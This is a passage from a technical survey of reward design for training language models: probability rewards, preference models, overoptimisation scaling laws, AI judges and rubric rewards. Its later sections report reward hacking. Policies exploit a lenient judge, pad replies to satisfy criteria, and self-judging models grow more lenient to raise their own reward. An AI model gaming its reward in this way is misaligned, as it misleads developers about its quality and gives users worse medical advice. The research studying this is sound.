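where the sum runs over all possible answers and 1[y = y*] is the exact-match reward. Every term is zero except the one for y*, so what remains is the probability of the reference answer. Averaging over the reasoning gives the same objective as exact-match training. It is also less noisy. If the policy would write y* 60% of the time after some reasoning, exact match returns a 1 or a 0 depending on which answer it happens to sample, while VeriFree returns 0.6 every time.

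VeriFree's derivation requires the reference answer y* to be the only correct string. If several strings are correct, the reward should be the sum of their probabilities, but VeriFree counts only the probability of y*. Suppose y* is "1/2". After reasoning A, the policy writes "1/2" half the time and "0.5" the other half, so it is always right. After reasoning B, it writes "1/2" 60% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. VeriFree gives A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 0.6, even though A leads to a correct answer more often.

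In principle, the remedy is to add up the probabilities of all acceptable forms. Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent answers for a set of mathematics problems and found that including them helped only slightly. One possible reason is that VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, which should make the other forms rarer over time.

They compared VeriFree with a model verifier on two collections of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Scores are percentages.

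| Policy size (parameters) | MMLU-Pro, model verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, model verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0 | 46.9 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 63.0 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 65.9 | 67.2 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier, or slightly better, without running a second model. The comparison is inexact because the verifier's reward also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length. The tests were multiple choice, so they show that the policy reasoned better, but not that the reward can handle answers in many forms.

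Longer answers cause another difficulty because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12, and if one of them is instead an unusual synonym with a probability of 0.01, the product falls to about 0.001. A method called RLPR uses the average token probability instead, which would be 0.90 without the synonym and 0.86 with it. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR's score ranks a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule-based one (50% would be chance). But averaging makes the reward no longer exactly equivalent to a pass/fail reward, and probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

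Averaging token probabilities can also hide a low probability on the word that matters most. For example, suppose the reference answer is "this drug is not safe during pregnancy", and each word is one token with a probability of 0.9. If the policy's reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion that the drug is safe, the probability of "not" might drop to 0.05, but the average would only fall from 0.90 to 0.78.

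### When a reference answer stops helping

All methods that use a reference answer work best when that answer is short. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. A longer response can still be easy to mark if it contains a short part that every correct response shares. For example, a two-page solution to a competition problem ends in one integer, and a long discussion of symptoms may end in one diagnosis.

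Good replies to a medical question often share no core answer. If a parent asks about a child's fever, one good reply might list the signs that call for emergency care, and another might first ask about the child's age and temperature. A model that judges equivalence should mark these replies as different, even though a doctor might approve of both. The probability that the policy assigns to a reference reply doesn't help much either. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 300-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹, and the average token probability mostly measures whether the policy shares the reference's phrasing. A reference reply may still show a judge what good advice looks like, but the judge then has to decide whether the policy's reply is as good as the reference, rather than whether it says the same thing.

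## What can a reward model learn when people disagree about quality?

Two good replies about a child's fever may share almost no wording, but a person can still say which they prefer. A reward model trained on such choices has to give each reply a single score, even when the choices conflict.

### From choices to scores

The usual method comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

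P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B). Only the gap between the scores matters. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the training loss for one comparison as

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))),

which is small when the chosen response scores much higher. If a share p of people choose A, the average loss is

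p log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(Δ)).

The slope of this curve is the predicted probability minus the observed share, 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) − p. It is zero when Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 70% of people prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 90% it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60.

A policy trained on these scores won't necessarily reproduce the split. If it only maximises expected reward, it should always write A, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it. In a group with eight copies of A and eight of B, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, however large the gap between their scores. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the size of the gap matter. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, a gap of 0.85 and a penalty of strength 1 lead the policy to write A 70% of the time, because exp(0.85) is about 7/3. At strength 0.1, it writes A about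 4,800 times as often as B.

### Divided or unsure?

A 70% preference for A can come from two different populations. In a divided population, 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. In an unsure population, each person picks A 70% of the time. If each person makes one choice, both populations produce the same data and the same reward gap of 0.85. But a developer could please everyone in the divided population by giving each person the version they like, while nobody in the unsure population has a firm preference for B.

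Asking the same people again would distinguish the two. Everyone in the divided population would repeat their choice, but people in the unsure population would do so only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, using replies from assistants that can use stored facts about the user. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of comparisons where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the result for slight preferences is close to the 58% expected from an unsure population.

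*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. It argues that the field lacks tools for telling where an annotation falls on this spectrum. Reading behaviour may offer clues. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who reread parts of the text tended to agree with others, while long, looping reading paths between the prompt and the responses were associated with disagreement.

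### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and their random lapses. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives.

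A small population shows how this can differ from a majority vote. Suppose patients compare a blunt, a gentle and a vague reply to the same medical question:

| Share of patients | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blunt | Gentle | Vague |
| 40% | Gentle | Vague | Blunt |

The blunt reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for an average of 0.60. The gentle reply wins 40% against the blunt one and 100% against the vague one, for an average of 0.70. The vague reply averages 0.20. The gentle reply therefore gets the highest score, although 60% of patients prefer the blunt one to it. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares, the gentle reply scores 0.31 higher than the blunt one. The model therefore predicts that 58% of patients prefer the gentle reply to the blunt one, but only 40% do. Without the vague reply in the data, the blunt reply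 would lead by 0.41. The order of two replies can thus depend on which other replies the developer asked people to compare.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant would benefit users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but the fitted reward for mentioning it is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

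No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, no matter how many it has, because each choice records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be useful because it stops a small group with extreme views from dominating the reward.

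Another weakness is that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer the vague reply to the gentle one, the gentle reply's average would drop to 0.40 and that group's favourite would win.

### Agreement and accuracy by kind of task

Researchers often measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites values of 0.27 for labelling the emotion in a text and 0.46 for labelling hate speech. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which supplied a written criterion for each comparison, reports 0.70 on a similar scale. But its annotators were a small group of PhD students, and the researchers discarded 23% of samples for poor criteria and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. The written criteria may therefore explain only part of the higher agreement.

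Reward-model accuracy also varies widely by task. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the one correct response out of four. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, used the same format for style. They generated four responses to each request, varying features such as formality, length and technicality, and then wrote prompts that each made one response the most suitable. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. One open model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, took both tests, where random guessing scores 25%:

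| What the model has to recognise | Tested by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An on-topic response | Malik and colleagues | 96.4% |
| Suitable compliance or refusal | Malik and colleagues | 94.0% |
| Factual accuracy | Malik and colleagues | 79.9% |
| Correct mathematics | Malik and colleagues | 77.0% |
| Obedience to a precise instruction | Malik and colleagues | 50.0% |
| The style that the prompt calls for | Zhou and Li | 49.2% |

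Subjectivity probably does not explain the low score for style, because the reward model does hardly better on the objective instructions in the row above, such as avoiding the letter u, which one line of code can check. The style test also states what the user wants, which removes most of the disagreement, so a reward model can misjudge style even when its input includes the relevant context.

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and success at picking the best of 16 responses. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate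 Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, on an earlier benchmark, higher scores among the top reward models correlated with worse results after training.

### How far can training push a learned score?

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and tracked the gold score while optimising against the smaller models' scores.

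They measured the amount of optimisation by d = √KL, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. One method, best-of-n, samples n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, which gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The change in gold score followed two formulas:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

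Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 147 samples, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

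Simple random noise would not make the gold score fall. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. The fall must therefore come from noise that isn't independent and normally distributed, or from systematic errors that the policy learns to exploit.

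The synthetic design shows how a reward model fails to copy a fixed judge, but the gold model applies one consistent standard, so the experiment includes no disagreement. The experiment also cannot detect a fault that the gold model shares with its copies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

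Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the best of M random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement takes many more draws. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. The permitted KL should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Less would waste information, and more would risk optimising the reward model's errors.

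They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%, so the experiment barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The pattern largely held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

That noise represents an unsure population, because every label comes from the same gold scores with some randomness added. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested a divided population. With a divided population, more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the Borda ranking, regardless of what that ranking leaves out.

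### Absolute scores and pairwise judges

Laboratories increasingly use *generative* reward models, which are language models that write a judgement, often after reasoning. These models can rate each response separately or compare two.

Scores tend to bunch together when a judge rates each answer separately. *QUEST* (2026), which describes a system for writing research reports, had a judge rate each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the reports scored close to full marks. *QUEST* then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model and return a win, tie or loss, but nearly every report lost. With either method, a group of attempts would often have nearly equal scores, leaving GRPO little to learn from.

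In Zhou and Li's style test, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model ordered 43.8% of pairs correctly when it rated responses separately and 58.2% when it ranked them together. Ties counted as errors, which may explain why the 43.8% is below the 50% expected from guessing. The Skywork model also scores responses separately but reached 70.0%, so the low accuracy seems to come from asking a language model for a rating on a coarse scale rather than from scoring responses separately.

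Comparing attempts can also help in training. *MatrixReward* (2026) reports an average of 63.02 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing when the judge compared attempts on each criterion, and 57.86 when it rated each attempt separately.

The drawback of comparing attempts in pairs is the number of judgements required. Rating 16 attempts takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120. AI judges may also favour whichever response comes first, and checking each pair in both orders doubles the total to 240. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns image generation, therefore uses comparisons to train the reward model but separate scores to train the policy. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparisons and repeats them with the order swapped. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks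 attempts through tournaments. A simple knockout among 16 needs only 15 comparisons, though its ranking of the early losers is unreliable.

The Chinese company StepFun used a method that needs fewer comparisons for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Its judge compares every attempt with the same reference response, so 16 attempts need 16 comparisons. The reward is a Bradley–Terry win rate calculated from the judge's confidence that the attempt is better. Two attempts that both lose to the reference can therefore get different rewards, whereas they would get the same reward if the judge only recorded a win, tie or loss. The company lowers the confidence score for excessive length and gives no reward to responses with invented citations. While training the judge, it also penalises correct verdicts that rest on faulty reasoning. This penalty improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. *Open Rubric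 System* (2026) also compares responses with a reference, and it uses programs to check any constraints that can be verified that way.

### Representing, personalising or choosing

None of these judges resolves a disagreement between people, because each still returns one verdict per pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement visible by having the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss for a comparison that A wins is

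−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A wide curve warns that hidden context strongly affects how people judge that response.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to provoke one. Another version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, cut this to 13% when they ranked replies by the bottom 1% of each distribution, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without ranking by the low end, the rate was 32%. Ranking this way lets the most critical standard decide, which is better suited to judging a dangerous reply than an unusual poem.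 The method counts both firm disagreement and random inconsistency as hidden context, so a wide distribution does not show which one caused it.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also learns a distribution, but first separates contradictory labels, which it treats as mistakes, from different opinions about how good a response is.

If people want different things, a developer can instead give the reward model information about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of generally good answers in which only one meets a particular user's stated needs. Without information about the user, the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. Reward models designed for personalisation did worse, scoring between 49% and 68%, but the dataset had only one question per user, which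 handicaps methods that learn from a person's earlier choices. Adding a user's history to an ordinary reward model's input made it less accurate. Personalisation also has limits in principle, since a patient's wishes should affect how bluntly a reply gives bad news but not which dose of a drug it calls safe.

The remaining option is to decide whose judgement counts, such as having physicians judge safety and patients judge tone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes combining people's preferences as a normative choice, and cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Developers make such a choice even when they discard comparisons that annotators disagreed on, because the reward model then learns only from the uncontested ones.

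*Hidden Consensus* also examines what a combined preference measures when several responses are acceptable. A 70% vote for one of two good replies produces the same reward gap, 0.85, as a 70% vote for a safe reply over a dangerous one. To make the reward treat those cases differently, a developer has to ask annotators whether each reply is acceptable, as well as which one they prefer.

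## Can a list of criteria make open-ended work gradable?

A preference label doesn't record a person's reasons for preferring one medical reply to another. A rubric includes such reasons in the reward as weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and distinguishes analytic rubrics, which rate several dimensions of quality, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes/no questions. Most rubric rewards use atomic rubrics.

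Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria. A language model can also write them, often from a reference answer, or draft them for experts to correct.

### From criteria to a score

For each criterion, the judge model returns a verdict v, which is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. HealthBench combines the verdicts using the weights w:

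reward = (sum of w × v over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A criterion with a negative weight describes something the reply should not do, so meeting it lowers the score. For example, if someone describes crushing chest pain, the rubric might give +5 for sending them to emergency care, +3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −4 for recommending an unsafe drug dose.

| Reply | Emergency care (+5) | Asks about duration (+3) | Unsafe dose (−4) | Reward |
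|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 8/8 = 1 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5 |
| D | No | Yes | No | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| E | Yes | No | Yes | (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125 |

In the table, reply C recommends an unsafe dose yet scores higher than reply D, which is harmless but incomplete. The weights produce this ranking, though whoever chose them may not have noticed. A single verdict can also change the reward a lot. If the judge overlooks the unsafe dose in reply E, the reply's reward rises from 0.125 to 0.625.

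Some rubrics phrase dangers as positive criteria, such as "avoids an unsafe dose", and divide by the sum of all the weights. Reply E then scores 5/12, or 0.42, and an empty reply scores 4/12 for doing no harm. This only rescales and shifts the scores for a given question, so although they look more generous, it makes no difference to GRPO as long as the judge's verdicts don't depend on the wording.

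*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) points out that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion. For a competition problem, the criterion is "the final answer is 117", its weight is 1, and a program can replace the judge. A repository's test suite can be one criterion, "all 121 tests pass", or 121 equally weighted criteria. In the second case, the reward is the pass rate, which has all the weaknesses of partial credit for code.

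### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions, and separately on a similar number of science questions. A language model wrote each rubric from a reference answer and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged 16 replies per question. In the best rubric method, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up weighted verdicts. Compared with asking the same judge for a rating from 1 to 10 without the rubric, this method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

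In another experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

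Grading with a list of criteria instead of an overall rating raised the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 points with one. A rubric written without a reference was barely better than an overall rating that used one, so much of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge in the reference. A more capable model can supply some of that knowledge when it writes the rubric. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%.

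HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It studied prompts with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". During training, a language model judged each requirement separately, and the reward was the fraction satisfied. Scores rose by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which a program marks by fixed rules.

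Dash and colleagues also explain when a checklist should beat a single overall verdict. If the judge's errors on K criteria are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K), so longer lists give steadier scores. But a reply that misses one of three requirements scores 2/3, even though it has failed the task as a whole. A checklist is therefore most useful when overall verdicts are noisy and failed replies get little partial credit.

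Other researchers use a judge only for criteria that a program cannot check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images. For a criterion with a checkable value, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it cannot fill in a value the response left out. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the method scored up to 4.7 points higher than the original model and 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on final answers alone, depending on the training data.

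A small amount of expert time can also be enough to build a useful rubric. At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria and combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of search quality. Rewards then differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass/fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6.7%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the experts' criteria, because the automatic measure also gave partial credit.

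### How good does the judge have to be?

A training run needs many thousands of grades, so the judge's price matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench and from PRBench, which has expert rubrics for legal and financial questions. The study then scored the trained policies by averaging grades from three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

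Grading 1,000 responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B. At those rates, grading a run of 96,000 responses costs about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Most of the saving comes from lower prices per token, but the expensive judges also reasoned for longer and graded one criterion at a time instead of up to three.

Averaged over the three subjects, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored 1.0 point below the policy trained with the best judge in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Policies trained with the cheapest judge that was at least 80% accurate scored 2.7 points below the best on average and achieved 82% of the improvement. On the full mix of HealthBench questions, however, the policy trained with the judge chosen this way scored 6.2 points below the best and achieved only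 46% of the improvement.

These gaps don't show that a $0.45 judge trains policies as well as a $133.20 one, because Claude Opus 4.6 only graded finished policies and was never used to train one. The comparison is with the best of the cheaper judges. The researchers also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies did, which makes the 1.0-point figure look too favorable, and they did not run controlled repeats to measure the effect of chance.

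The results on HealthBench's hard questions show that a cheap judge can work well, but a weak one can fail badly. The F1 score measures how closely a judge agrees with the expensive judges. It penalizes both wrongly given and wrongly withheld credit, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
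| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | n/a | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Measuring how often a judge agrees with the expensive judges before training can rule out a very bad judge, but it cannot reliably identify a good one. LFM2 24B, the least accurate judge, still improved the largest policy but made the other two worse, and the smallest policy's replies shrank from about 800 tokens to roughly one. Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive judges as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every policy trained with it scored lower than it had at the start.

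The average gaps also hide declines in the smaller models' scores. Using GPT oss 20B as the judge, at $0.08 per 1,000 responses, raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on the full mix of HealthBench questions from 0.33 to 0.37. But the 4-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 0.38 to 0.36, and the smallest policy's fell from 0.29 to 0.26.

Using the policy as its own judge is even cheaper, but Dash and colleagues found that it needs safeguards. Training that improves the model's replies also changes how it judges them, so the model can raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Without safeguards, one model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates. Self-judging cannot fully explain why Qwen3 8B failed as a judge, because its rewards also ruined the two smaller policies, which were separate models.

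### Wrong verdicts

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria describe quality poorly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these causes. They trained policies on medical and science questions with one of two judges, either GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same replies against the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's had to come from how they applied the criteria.

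Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share of this credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, also peaked on HealthBench after 200 updates and then lost a quarter of its gain.

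They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires two things and the reply contains one.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The judge infers a statement that the reply never made. This resembles the "vacuous credit" in *MetaRubric*, which tests for it by removing the required evidence from a reply and checking whether the judge still gives credit.
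- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The reply mentions the right topic but not the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria may reduce the most common kind, but *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns against splitting too far and recommends the smallest *meaningful* unit. If "gives the correct dose for the child's weight" becomes "gives a dose" and "the dose suits the child's weight", a reply with a dangerous dose earns credit for the first criterion.

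Plesner and colleagues may have been more optimistic about cheap judges partly because they trained for fewer updates. They ran about 100 on HealthBench, whereas the decline Mahmoud and colleagues observed began after 200. The two studies used different batch sizes and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, but they noticed that replies to PRBench questions grew to nearly 5,000 tokens, the maximum length.

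### Wrong rubrics

A better judge cannot make up for a bad list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the strong judge, then had the frontier panel compare it with the original model. Given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

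The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Replies became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the panel consisted of three models, not physicians, though all three agreed on the direction of each change.

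The same policy's HealthBench score kept rising throughout training. Criteria that check whether a reply contains something make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so the rise may partly reflect longer, more crowded replies. This weakens the HealthBench evidence for both rubric rewards and cheap judges.

Some qualities are hard to capture in a list of criteria because a reply can fall short of them in so many ways. A physician can list the facts a reply must include, but not every way it might mislead, ramble or sound too sure. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that useful pitfall criteria are hard to write because the author has to anticipate what the policy will get wrong.

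Other qualities depend on the reply as a whole. Whether a detail about a rare side effect is essential or clutter may depend on what else the reply contains. Intent is also hard to capture. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of the request "improve my Spanish", where a rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, even if the user's writing shows that they are far beyond that level. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several model responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

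### Stopping easy criteria from outweighing essential ones

Even good criteria can produce a bad reward when added together. Suppose the chest-pain rubric gives 5 points for recommending emergency care and 1 point for each of ten easy criteria, such as using clear headings. A reply that meets all ten but never mentions emergency care scores 0.67, while one that only sends the patient to hospital scores 0.33. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies learn to exploit this. Their replies met more criteria than the untrained model's but were less appropriate, as judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the scores were combined changed how severe this decline was.

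*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by grouping criteria into dimensions and requiring all the criteria in a dimension to be met together. Yu and colleagues instead set the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. In the example, this ranks the reply that mentions emergency care above the other one, whatever the other one contains. But if the policy rarely meets the essential criteria, nearly every attempt scores zero and the reward becomes as sparse as a pass/fail check.

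### Rubrics that change during training

When a rubric is fixed, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every update. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignore some criteria at each update. They use the same selection for every reply in a group so that the scores remain comparable. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench's hard questions peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's scores rose to 72%.

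Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over updates 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. In medicine the peak score hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. A developer who could use the stronger judge for occasional checks would have done slightly better on the medical questions by stopping the ordinary run at its peak than by using dropout.

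Random dropout also works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Dropout changes which criteria count, but it cannot add one that the author forgot. Adaptive rubrics add criteria during training, for example by comparing the policy's latest replies and noting what distinguishes the better ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such rubrics, along with criteria that penalise known tricks, among the ways to reduce hacking. New criteria can address faults that nobody foresaw, but only after someone or something recognises them. *QUBRIC* (2026) instead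 narrows the question until a precise rubric is possible.

### Critics that look for the likeliest failure

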